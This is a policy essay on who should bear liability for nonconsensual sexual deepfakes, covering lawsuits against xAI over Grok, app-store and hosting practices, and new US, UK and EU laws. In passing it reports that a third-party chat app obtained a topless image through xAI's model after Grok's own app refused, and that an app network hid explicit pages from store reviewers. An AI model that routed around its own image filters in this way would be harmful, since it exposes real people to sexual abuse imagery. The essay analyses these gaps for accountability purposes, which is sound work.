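Even with the filter in place in this example, 400 people still suffer $8 million of harm, and under the proposal in *Deepfake Liability*, the company has met its duty by taking reasonable safeguards and pays them nothing. Stricter liability would compensate them, but it would also increase the pressure on the company to refuse too many requests. These figures all depend on putting a price on humiliation. Someone who thinks a woman has a right not to appear in a fake nude would say that this right should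 not be for sale, even where the filter costs more than the harm it prevents.

Small developers have a different complaint, that one large verdict would close them and that they can't buy insurance against it. The worry is realistic, since Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The risk-utility test helps small firms somewhat. A company with 10,000 users and the same rate of abuse would cause $200,000 of harm, so no sensible court would expect it to spend $3 million on a filter, though it might expect the company to use a cheap existing one. Product liability also applies to commercial sellers, which should leave out most volunteers, such as those in the face-swapping project. A small company that charges for a risky product has less reason to complain, because if it can't pay for the injuries it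 causes, somebody else will bear them.

### Different makers, different safeguards

The case against makers is stronger if they can make abuse harder, and some voice-cloning companies have done so. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning products. Four let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio with no technical check that the speaker had agreed. They asked users only to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone it. The other two took steps that made cloning without consent harder, such as asking for a recorded statement of consent. Four of the six companies required no more than a name or an email address to open an account, which would make a fraudster difficult to trace.

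All six companies sold much the same service, so the two with stronger checks show that a company can have them and stay in business. The test was small, and the products may have changed since. It measured whether safeguards existed, not how much fraud they prevented.

Lawyers make a comparison of this kind in *Doe v. X.AI*, a proposed class action against xAI. A class action is a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of a larger group. Their complaint describes several layers of protection that it says competitors use. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, it alleges that Google and OpenAI remove sexual and abusive material from their training data and that xAI does not. OpenClassActions' *Class Action Filed Against xAI* lists the other layers:

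- A prompt filter checks the user's request before the model acts on it.
- A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, tells it to refuse nonconsensual deepfakes. Grok's published one allegedly said that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content."
- An image classifier examines the finished picture and blocks it if it breaks the rules.

These are one side's allegations, and one is probably too strong. The complaint reportedly claims that Grok could not have made the deepfakes if xAI had filtered its training data. But many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis, and a model can learn to draw bikinis from ordinary holiday photos. Checking the request and the finished image would have done more to prevent the deepfakes, because both checks can take into account that the user is altering somebody else's photo.

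### The lawsuits against xAI

The lead plaintiff in *Doe*, a woman from South Carolina, posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X on January 2, 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, and she feared that her employer or colleagues would see it. Her lawyers filed the case in a federal court in California on January 23. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) calls Grok a "product" in its first sentence and says that Grok itself undresses women. This wording suits both the claim of defective design and the argument that xAI creates the images.

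The suit now has four plaintiffs, and xAI's first challenges to it have been procedural. The company asked the judge to halt the case and move it to Texas, as KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports. The judge refused to do either, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. On July 30 a judge also let the women keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

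St. Clair, who has a son with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York on January 15. She says that Grok made sexual images of her, some from a photo taken when she was a child. Her claims include defective design, negligence and unjust enrichment (MLex, *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes*, 2026), so her case is close to the one that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues recommend. Her attorney is Carrie Goldberg, who warned in 2019 that most revenge-porn laws did not cover deepfakes.

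On the same day, xAI moved the case to a federal court and sued St. Clair in Texas. According to Newsday, xAI argued that she had broken her user agreement, which requires people to sue the company in a federal court in Texas. Her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying," according to Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026).

She has lost the early rulings. In January a federal judge in New York denied her request for an immediate order against xAI but told the company to explain why he should not grant one, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026) reports. By July the court had decided to send her case to Texas. A judge refused to delay the move while she asked an appeals court to prevent it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). These rulings were procedural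 and did not settle whether Grok is defective.

A third dispute suggests that xAI's user agreement may be hard to enforce. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy case unrelated to deepfakes, a federal judge in California refused on August 13 to make the plaintiff litigate in Texas. According to PPC Land, she reasoned that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not displayed the terms conspicuously enough to form a contract. Other judges may disagree, especially about people who signed up another way. But if the terms don't bind a user, xAI also can't rely on the clause that requires that user to cover its losses from victims' lawsuits. Victims who never opened an account have not agreed to the terms in any case.

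Other American suits test how far a maker's responsibility extends. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm representing three minors in a California class action, accuses xAI of knowingly designing and profiting from a generator that made child sexual abuse material from their photos, and of refusing standard precautions. The firm says that xAI profited partly by licensing its technology to other companies' apps. If the court accepts that claim, xAI could be responsible for images that people made without visiting Grok. Another proposed class action, which Law360 describes in *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that xAI used abusive images from Grok to train it further, which would be the company's own wrong regardless of what its users had done.

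The city of Baltimore and families in Arkansas have also sued xAI. Because Baltimore is a city, it cannot rely on a duty to the person pictured in a fake nude and needs another legal basis.

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, sued SpaceXAI, Musk's merged company, on June 3. She says that people used Grok to make fake sexual images of her. Her claim is for misuse of private information, which avoids the question of whether software is a product. English courts ask whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy and then weigh it against freedom of expression. A false picture may still count as private information, because the Court of Appeal held in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that information can be private whether or not it is true.

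Privacy law has also produced the clearest official finding against the company. In June 2026 Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. Unlike the American rulings, this decision was about what the company had done. But it is not a court judgment. Under Canada's federal privacy law for private companies, the Commissioner mostly makes recommendations, and a court must enforce them if a company refuses to comply. Regulators in Britain and Ireland had opened their own data-protection investigations in February.

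### Makers out of reach

Many toolmakers lack the address, wealth and courtroom lawyers that a company like xAI has. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues worry that if safeguards remain voluntary, part of the industry might come to specialize in users who want harmful deepfakes. This has already happened, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found when it counted 181 nudification websites. Their operators may be anonymous or live in a country that ignores American judgments, and they can reopen under another name. The three scholars give the same reasons for not relying on lawsuits against users.

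Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The article suggests that a developer could meet its duty by including safeguards and using a license that forbids removing them. That standard is lenient, given how little Stable Diffusion's license did to prevent abuse. A court that took the economic argument seriously would also ask what the developer could have done before release, such as leaving sexual images out of the training data.

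Suing makers will therefore do most to improve the products of companies that are already fairly easy to regulate. An anonymous website owner is hard to sue, but he still needs other companies to host the site, show his advertisements and process payments, and those companies are much easier to find.

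## The argument that app stores and other distributors are responsible

iPhone owners get nearly all their apps from Apple's App Store, and most Android users rely on Google Play. Both companies review apps before listing them, and both can remove an app or ban its developer without going to court.

In May 2026 more than 50 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against the two stores. In their letter, the groups accused the stores of "driving and profiting from the deepfake abuse epidemic," according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organization that joined them.

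The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, published that April, supports the word "driving". Researchers at the American watchdog group typed seven search terms, most of them explicit, into both stores and tested the first ten apps that each search returned. Of the 46 different apps in Apple's results, 18 could show a clothed woman nude or scantily dressed, as could 20 of the 49 on Google Play. Apple's autocomplete suggested further searches that led to nine such apps. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for such an app, and Apple sells and places those advertisements itself.

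The test shows that the stores helped to meet the demand, but not that they created it, because people who type such words already know roughly what they want. The stores also earn money from this demand, through the advertisements developers buy and the commission on purchases inside the apps.

American courts have sometimes held the owner of a market responsible for what its vendors sell. In *Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996), a federal appeals court let a record company sue the operator of a swap meet where vendors sold counterfeit tapes. The operator could have evicted the vendors, and it made money from the customers they attracted. The Supreme Court's *Cox* decision has since narrowed one of the two grounds for that ruling but did not change the other, vicarious liability. *Fonovisa* concerned copyright, so it does not directly help a victim of a deepfake. But Apple and Google have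 more control than the swap meet's operator did, because they review apps before listing them, and they take a percentage of each sale.

A similar argument applies to advertising networks. According to Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project reported in September that Meta had failed to detect 332 ads that year containing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Many of the ads promoted nudification apps, and some used photos of real children.

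### Four accounts for a 13-year-old

In October the Tech Transparency Project published *Broken Promises* (2026), a test of what a young teenager could download. The researchers created two Apple and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old American boy. On one Apple account and one Google account, they turned on parental controls, limited the boy to apps rated for his age, and required a parent's approval for downloads and purchases. They ran 14 searches on each account and tested the first 15 apps that came up, using AI-generated photos of women who do not exist.

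Both stores blocked several of the most explicit search terms, but ordinary phrases about editing photos and videos still led to apps that could sexualize a picture. The four accounts reached 135 different apps of this kind. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) gives the numbers for each account:

| Account | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
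| Default settings | 61 apps | 47 apps |
| Parental controls on | 24 apps | 51 apps |

Parental controls apparently helped on Apple's store and made no useful difference on Google's. The researchers played both parent and child, and they approved every download that the store rated as suitable for a 13-year-old. A stricter or better-informed parent might have refused. The weakness lay in the ratings, which depend on what developers disclose about their own apps. One face-swapping app in Apple's store was rated for ages four and up but produced a fully nude image from a simple written instruction. Its developer later tightened the filter and asked for a higher rating.

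The researchers also found that the imaginary boy could use a gift card to buy an app's paid features without his parent receiving any notice. Apple said that this should not have happened and that it was investigating. By September 28 Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google six, but the copies already on the test phones kept working.

The test did not measure how many real teenagers use these apps. The group also counted apps that could put a clothed woman into a bikini or lingerie, and it did not say how many of the 135 could make a full nude.

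### What the $3.9 billion measures

The group reported that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue worldwide. Campaigners have repeated these totals more than any other result of the test, but they are a poor measure of nudification because, as Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* (2026) points out, they cover everything people do with the apps. *Négyéveseknek is ajánlott volt olyan alkalmazás, amellyel hamis meztelen képeket lehet készíteni* (2026), from Képernyőidő, a Hungarian site about children and technology, names two of the apps: CapCut, a video editor from the owner of TikTok, and Picsart, a popular photo editor. Most of their customers presumably pay for ordinary editing, such as trimming videos or adding text to pictures.

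The group's earlier counts also suggest that such editors earn most of the revenue. In January the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store, with combined revenue of $117 million. The October list was only somewhat longer, but its apps had 33 times as much revenue. Nudification is unlikely to have grown that much in nine months, so most likely a few very large general-purpose products joined the list.

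All these figures are estimates by AppMagic, a market research company. AppMagic works out downloads and revenue from an app's position in the stores' charts, then adjusts the results with its own data, according to its *Monetization Report 2025*.

Some commentators have also attributed all of the apps' revenue to the stores. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, wrote that Apple and Google had made $3.9 billion from nudification apps "such as Grok." The stores keep only part of that money. Apple's *App Store Connect Help* defines a developer's proceeds as the customer's price minus taxes and Apple's commission. Grok is also a poor example, because the group tested its app in April and left it out of the tally after it refused to undress women.

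The stores have usually taken a commission of between 15% and 30%. If customers paid the full $3.9 billion, the stores' share would be roughly $600 million to $1.2 billion, most of it probably from ordinary editing. The more suspect apps in the April report had made $122 million over their lifetimes, which implies a commission of about $18 million to $37 million.

That is a very small sum for Apple, which takes in more than $400 billion a year, so the April report's suggestion that the stores tolerate these apps for the money is not very convincing. Neglect seems a more likely explanation. But the stores could easily do without this income, so they can hardly argue that enforcement would cost them valuable business.

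### What the stores say in reply

Apple and Google both forbid nudification apps and say they remove those they find. In its statement on the October test, Apple blamed developers who add the forbidden function after an app passes review, a tactic known as bait-and-switch. Google spokesman Dan Jackson said in April that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the age ratings on Google Play.

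Some app functions are hard to see. A WIRED investigation published in November, quoted in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026), found more than 400 linked apps and web domains that posed as everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaches. Under certain conditions, they loaded a hidden page where users could turn a photo of a real person into sexual images and videos, including scenes of rape.

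Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, who took the apps' code apart, told WIRED that after each download, the app sent the network's server details such as the user's language and where the user had come from. The server then selected either the explicit version or the harmless one. People who arrived through the network's ads on Facebook and Instagram apparently tended to get the explicit version. A reviewer at Apple or Google, who would not have arrived that way, could have opened the same app and found nothing wrong.

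Some later accounts count 400 apps, but that number includes web domains. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that investigators traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026), Apple removed 19 apps, and Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025.

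This is good evidence that inspecting an app once, before release, will miss some abuse, but weaker evidence that the stores could not have known. The network had been publishing for about a year, at times releasing dozens of items a week, and its customers paid through Apple and Google. A store can look for bursts of related apps, and it can retest an app after release from an ordinary account that has clicked on the app's own ads. Bouchaud found the hidden page without the developer and payment records that Apple and Google hold.

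The stores also object to removing software that has no hidden function. An Apple spokesman, Adam Dema, told the Guardian that some apps on the October list were conventional photo and video editors with legitimate and widely used features. If Apple removed every app that can put a person in a bikini, it would have to remove CapCut, and it might also have to remove shops' apps that let customers try on swimwear virtually.

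Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Another 16 refused some attempts but not all. Most of these apps are marketed as toys for making friends laugh, and many customers no doubt use them that way. Removing all 109 would punish those customers for what others might do.

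But the other 30 apps refused every attempt and still swapped faces, so a store could require apps to refuse such requests instead of removing them. Some developers have added refusals under pressure. When the Tech Transparency Project retested three apps from its January report, they no longer produced nudes, although they still put women in bikinis. Other developers said they had tightened their filters after the group contacted them. The objection about lawful tools is therefore a strong argument against mass removal but a much weaker one against requiring a filter.

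A filter in one app does not stop another app from making deepfakes with the same model. The group found that Grok's own app refused to undress a woman in a picture, while an unrelated chat app that sent its pictures to xAI produced an image of her topless. The chat app's developer, in Tokyo, said he had not known that Grok could do this. A store therefore has to test each app rather than rely on the reputation of the model behind it.

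A developer's size may also affect how the stores enforce their rules. Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) notes that Apple threatened to remove Grok over sexualized deepfakes but did not. Keeping Grok is defensible because it has many lawful uses, and the threat may have encouraged xAI to improve the app. Still, Apple would probably have removed a small developer's app if it had produced what Grok did in January.

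### San Francisco's letters and Apple's new rules

In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that the letters concerned 13 apps. That headline and the OECD's *San Francisco Orders Apple and Google to Remove AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) describe the letters as orders, but a cease-and-desist letter is a demand from a party that may sue, and only a court could have ordered the companies to comply. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple still removed several apps within days.

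Thirteen apps is a small part of what researchers had already found, but a letter that names particular apps can matter more than a general complaint because of California's Assembly Bill 621, which took effect in January 2026. The law lets public prosecutors sue companies that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service to operate. It presumes that a company is acting knowingly if it keeps serving such a business for 30 days after receiving notice with evidence, so a company that ignored a detailed letter would find it hard to claim ignorance.

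Apple revised its guidelines for developers on October 16, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the test with teenage accounts. The new text explicitly prohibits apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and requires developers to prevent and remove such images. Apple also tightened its rule against hidden or dormant features.

Tsai, a software developer who writes about Apple, objected that the company had announced the change while admitting that its rules already banned these apps. Apple said in the announcement that it has "long" prohibited pornographic material and that it already forbids hidden features. Tsai thinks Apple's reviewers cannot stop bait-and-switch and can only punish it afterward. Sherman, who campaigns for UltraViolet Action, described the change as a minimum.

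They are right that a clearer ban does little against developers who were already lying to get past the old one. The people behind the network that WIRED exposed hid its explicit pages, so they must have known the pages were forbidden. The revision could matter more for the developers of ordinary editors. A duty to prevent nonconsensual images requires them to consider what customers will do with their product, whereas a general rule against pornography mostly limits what they put in it. Such a duty might well lead an honest developer to improve a careless filter.

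Stricter enforcement also harms some developers. Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran Apple's app review, says he deliberately kept the guidelines vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and so that dishonest developers could not look for loopholes. In articles that Tsai quotes, he argues that this vagueness becomes a trap when developers who misread the guidelines lose every app they own. He describes how Apple closed the account of an AI photo app's maker for misleading conduct, in a notice that did not identify the app or the conduct.

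Shoemaker tells only the developer's side, and Apple may have had evidence that it did not disclose. But his complaint fits the stores' incentives, because Apple loses almost nothing by banning an innocent small developer and may face a scandal if it fails to ban a guilty one. Campaigners who want faster removals should therefore also want notices that give reasons, and appeals decided by someone other than the original reviewer.

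### Hosts of code and models

Websites that host code and models face a similar choice, but they usually don't take commissions or review uploads before publication. GitHub faced an early case in 2019, when copies of DeepNude appeared there after its makers had withdrawn it. GitHub removed the copies under its rule against sexually obscene content. It let the face-swapping project that Widder and colleagues later studied stay up behind a login page. Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale discuss GitHub's treatment of deepfake software in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), a study of how such hosts make their decisions.

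GitHub's decision to remove DeepNude and keep the face-swapping project makes sense, because DeepNude had a single purpose and the other program had many. The rule GitHub cited fits less well, because DeepNude's code is not itself an obscene picture. Gorwa and Veale argue that AI systems are unusually hard to moderate because they can both contain content and serve as open-ended tools, while most hosts wrote their rules for content. In 2024 GitHub adopted a rule about tools, which prohibits projects that their developers design or promote for making nonconsensual intimate images. Under this rule, GitHub would still treat the two projects the same way, but with a better justification.

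A rule about design and promotion does not cover a general image editor that has no filter. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes how AI Forensics examined such editors in July 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. The study covered Spaces, which are small applications that visitors can use on the site without downloading a model. The researchers gave the most popular image-editing Spaces the same undisguised six-word request to make a clothed woman topless, and seven of the top nine complied. Of all the tools they audited, 3% had any moderation.

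Nine tools are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole site, but they are the ones visitors are most likely to find. The 3% figure covers more tools, but it measures whether a Space had any check at all. Together, the results suggest that the tools complied because nobody had tried to stop them, since even a simple filter would have blocked a plain request. According to Stan, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

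Hugging Face could answer, like GitHub, that it stores other people's work and that researchers need open models. That is a good answer for files that people download and run at home, but a less persuasive one for Spaces, which run on cloud computers that the site provides. For Spaces, Hugging Face could require a check on edits to photos of people while leaving the underlying models available to download. Like other filters, this would mainly stop unskilled users. Hosts do change their rules when somebody with leverage insists, as Civitai, a rival library, did under pressure from payment firms.

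European lawmakers were then close to banning nudification apps. AI Forensics also argued that such a ban would miss tools like these, which nobody sells as apps or advertises for undressing people.

### How far American law reaches

A victim who sued an app store in the United States would first have to deal with Section 230. The developer supplies the app, so a claim that Apple or Google should not have listed it resembles a claim against a publisher. Under traditional defamation law, a distributor of printed matter, such as a bookshop, becomes liable once it knows, or has reason to know, that what it sells is libelous. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), however, a federal appeals court held that telling an online service about harmful material does not by itself end its immunity under Section 230, and most American courts have followed that decision. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent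 state laws, so a store could raise it against a suit under California's new statute.

A federal judge in California applied Section 230 to Google Play in September 2026. The plaintiffs had proposed a class action over apps used for "pig butchering," a fraud in which criminals win a victim's trust and then persuade them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. According to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, the plaintiffs accused Google of falsely advertising its store as safe. A claim about a company's own promises can sometimes avoid Section 230, because the company wrote them. The judge nonetheless held that Section 230 barred these claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite their complaint.

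The ruling does not bind other courts, but it is discouraging for deepfake victims, who would make similar claims that a store listed a harmful app and assured the public that its apps were safe. Suing over the stores' search suggestions would probably not help much, since courts have often treated ranking and recommending other people's material as part of publishing it.

The stores' defense may be weaker on payments. In 2022 another federal judge in California heard claims that Apple, Google and Facebook had profited from illegal gambling apps. He held that Section 230 protected the companies when they offered the apps, but not when they processed players' payments. The same reasoning could apply to a store that sells credits for making fake nudes. But the gamblers could ask for their own money back. A woman in a fake nude has bought nothing from the store, so she would need a separate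 law against taking her abuser's money. California's statute on those who knowingly help deepfake services may be such a law, if it survives a challenge under Section 230.

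## The argument for dividing responsibility along the whole chain

Users, toolmakers and distributors can each point to someone else who had more control over an abusive image, and each is partly right. Some campaigners and legal scholars therefore want to hold every party responsible for the part of the chain it controls.

On this view, blame doesn't shrink when several people share it. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian is no less guilty because a bar kept serving him, and the bar's owner can't excuse himself by saying that the driver caused the crash. But compensation does have to be divided, so if the pedestrian's injuries cost $100,000, somebody has to decide how much the driver and the bar each pay. A plan to divide responsibility therefore has to settle both what each party must do and who compensates the victim when a party fails to do it.

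### Two proposals

Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, concentrate on what each party must do. Writing for the campaign group Control AI, they argue from the shape of the supply chain. A handful of companies develop the strongest image models and a few more rent out the computing power, but billions of people could use the result, and nobody can withdraw software that users have already downloaded. They conclude that punishing users will never be enough. They would make it a crime to create or spread a deepfake, let victims sue, and hold three kinds of company liable for negligence:

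- Model developers would have to show that they had taken steps to stop their models from making sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, that users could not easily get around those steps, and that the training data contained no illegal material.
- Model providers, which give users access to a model, would have to watch for people trying to make deepfakes and cut them off.
- Compute providers, which rent out processors, would have the same duty as model providers.

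Miotti and Wasil compare the last two duties to the rules that make banks verify their customers and report suspicious transfers. For developers, they cite GPS chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can guide a missile with them. That limit hardly affects lawful customers, because few of them travel that fast. Deepfake generators have no such threshold, since a film studio and an abuser can ask for the same face swap. A ban on sexualizing uploaded photos of real people comes closest to one, and the GPS comparison supports that narrow rule better than it supports a ban on all deepfakes.

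The plan is also stricter than the word "negligence" suggests. Users can often strip the filters from an open-weight model, so its developer could rarely show that the filters were hard to get around. In practice the rule would push developers to keep image models on their own servers, which Miotti and Wasil seem to favor. Compute providers could check customers' identities fairly easily, but they would have to inspect private work to learn what those customers were generating. They also have no control over someone who runs a model on a home computer.

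In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, the law scholars Lui and Miglionico discuss fraud and are more concerned with who pays. The scammer is usually anonymous, investigations are expensive, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that he meant to deceive. Britain's Online Safety Act requires social networks to limit fraudulent content but does not make them directly liable to victims. Lui and Miglionico would divide liability among the scammer, the software developer, the social network and the financial firm. Developers and social networks would also need a license before releasing their software, and regulators could test it first under supervision.

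Licensing is the weaker half of this plan, because a scammer can use unlicensed software from abroad while an honest volunteer programmer would have to apply for a licence. Sharing the losses is more promising, because the bank and the social network are easy to find. For financial firms, Lui and Miglionico would build on the Consumer Duty, a British rule that requires such firms to avoid foreseeable harm to their customers. They admit that it does not cover every industry.

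### How British banks share the cost of scams

Britain already divides the losses from one kind of fraud. In an authorized push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer, for example by calling a woman in her son's cloned voice. Under rules the Payment Systems Regulator introduced on October 7, 2024, the victim's bank must reimburse up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. It may deduct up to £100, and it can recover half of what it pays from the bank that received the transfer.

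Suppose the woman sends £10,000. If her bank deducts the full £100, she gets back £9,900, and each bank pays £4,950. Her bank may take up to 35 business days if it needs more information, but it can't refuse to reimburse her on the grounds that the other bank was more careless. It can refuse if she took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, though gross negligence is no reason to refuse if she was too vulnerable to protect herself.

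The equal split also changes the banks' incentives. Under the previous voluntary code, the victim's bank bore nearly all the cost of refunds, so the bank where the criminal held his account lost little by failing to notice him. Now that bank pays half. In the first three months, according to the regulator, banks returned 86% of the money that victims lost in eligible scams. This is good evidence that victims get paid, but it does not show that scams have decreased.

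The rules cover transfers between British accounts by individuals, very small businesses and small charities. They would not have helped Arup, which is too large and was defrauded through its Hong Kong office. They also leave out the voice-cloning company and the social network where the scammer may have found his victim. In November 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on payment rules under which a platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to repay the banks that had reimbursed the victims.

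This model depends on conditions that rarely hold for sexual deepfakes. A bank transfer has a known amount and a record that names both banks, and a regulator supervises them. Nora, the student in the earlier example, has suffered a loss that can't be measured in pounds, and she may never learn which model made the picture or who owns the website. A fixed split could still work between the companies she can identify, but a legislature would first have to set the compensation for the injury.

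### What the new laws require

Lawmakers have not adopted either proposal in full, but recent laws together cover most of the chain. The Take It Down Act, which became US law on May 19, 2025, covers users and platforms. California's Assembly Bill 621 adds companies that help deepfake pornography services. In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought into force the offenses of creating or requesting an intimate deepfake of an adult. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) deals with nudification tools, and *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) deals with tools for making child abuse images. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds both kinds of tool to the AI Act's prohibited practices.

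| Law | Conduct | Mental state | Who is liable | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, publication | Publishing a realistic intimate deepfake | Knowing publication, plus a further condition: for adult victims, intent to harm or actual harm; for minors, intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire | Users | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor | May 19, 2025 |
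| Take It Down Act, removal | Leaving a reported image up for more than 48 hours | No intent needed; a valid report starts the clock | Platforms | Civil penalties of over $50,000 per violation | May 19, 2026 |
| UK creation offenses | Creating or requesting an intimate deepfake of an adult | Intent, and no reasonable belief in consent | Users | As enacted, six months in prison and an unlimited fine | February 6, 2026 |
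| UK nudification offense | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool | What a reasonable person would think the tool is for | Toolmakers and suppliers | Three years in prison and a fine | June 29, 2026 |
| UK child abuse tool offense | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a tool | Possessors and suppliers must prove they had no reason to suspect | Toolmakers, suppliers and users | Five years in prison and a fine | Not yet in late August 2026 |
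| EU AI Act amendment | Marketing or using a system that makes intimate deepfakes or child abuse images | For makers, intended purpose or foreseeable output; for users, purpose | Toolmakers and professional users | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | December 2, 2026 |
| California AB 621 | Disclosing a sexual deepfake, or helping someone do so | For disclosure, knew or should have known there was no consent; for helpers, knowledge or recklessness | Users, toolmakers and distributors | Damages of $50,000, or $250,000 with malice, plus civil penalties in public suits | January 1, 2026 |

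American federal law punishes the user for publishing a deepfake, whereas British law also punishes him for making one. *Sharing images without consent*, by the law firm Richard Nelson LLP, explains that he commits the offense if he intentionally creates the image without the person's consent or a reasonable belief that she consented. British ministers also want social networks to act before they receive complaints. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) confirms a plan to make creating and requesting such images "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act, which would place stronger duties on platforms.

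The Crime and Policing Act also provides for a deadline like the American one. Platforms must take down a nonconsensual intimate image as soon as they reasonably can, and within 48 hours of a report, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) adds that individuals can face criminal liability for failing to comply. That threat may motivate managers more than a fine on the company would.

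The British ban on nudification tools closes a gap that Miotti and Wasil noticed in an earlier bill. That bill made liability depend on the toolmaker's intention, and they feared that the maker of an undressing app could claim he only meant to help consenting adults. Under section 99, his intention does not matter if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think he supplied the app to make intimate deepfakes. He can then avoid conviction only by proving that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent nonconsensual use. The final text also drops the "sole purpose" test that Liz Kendall had described, so the maker of an undressing app could not avoid liability by adding a few harmless filters.

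Distributors get more protection. A company that stores a nudification tool for a customer commits no offense if it did not know what the tool was and promptly removes it once it finds out. Directors and managers are guilty of their company's offense only if they consented to it or connived at it.

The offense concerning child abuse tools is stricter, because merely possessing one is a crime. This could cause problems for researchers who need such a tool to test safeguards. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, a minister will be able to authorize organizations to hold these tools for purposes such as testing. In late August, two months after the ban on nudification tools took effect, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) still marked the offense as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

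The EU's ban on AI nudification tools is part of a law to simplify the AI Act. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Member states' governments and the European Parliament each added a version after the Grok scandal. The ban took effect on December 2, before all of the enforcement was in place. A week earlier, 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium's parliament had not yet set a date to vote on the necessary law.

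### What counts as a banned tool

A legislature can define a banned tool by its purpose, its capabilities, or its lack of safeguards. An app called an undresser would be banned under any of these definitions, but the choice largely determines whether the maker of a general-purpose generator faces legal risk.

| Law | How it defines the tool | Consequence for a general-purpose generator |
|---|---|---|
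| Take It Down Act | It bans no tool | None for the generator itself; a platform that hosts its images must remove reported ones |
| UK creation offenses | They ban no tool | None for the toolmaker, but the user commits a crime whatever software he uses |
| UK nudification offense | Purpose, with safeguards as a defense | Usually lawful, though a feature built for sexual images of real people could be an offense |
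| UK child abuse tool offense | Purpose | Lawful unless somebody adapts it for such images, and then even possession is an offense |
| EU AI Act amendment | Purpose, or capability combined with missing safeguards | Banned unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards |
| California AB 621 | Primary purpose of the service | Not a deepfake pornography service, but its maker could still be liable for recklessly helping an abuser |

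The EU test is the only one of these that clearly covers a careless general-purpose product. Such a system is illegal if intimate deepfakes of real people are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome," users can get them without significant technical modification, and the maker lacks adequate safeguards. Examples of safeguards in the regulation's preamble include cleaned training data, filters on requests and outputs, and a way to report abuse. Safeguards need not be perfect, but they must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The maker must also respond to reports of misuse.

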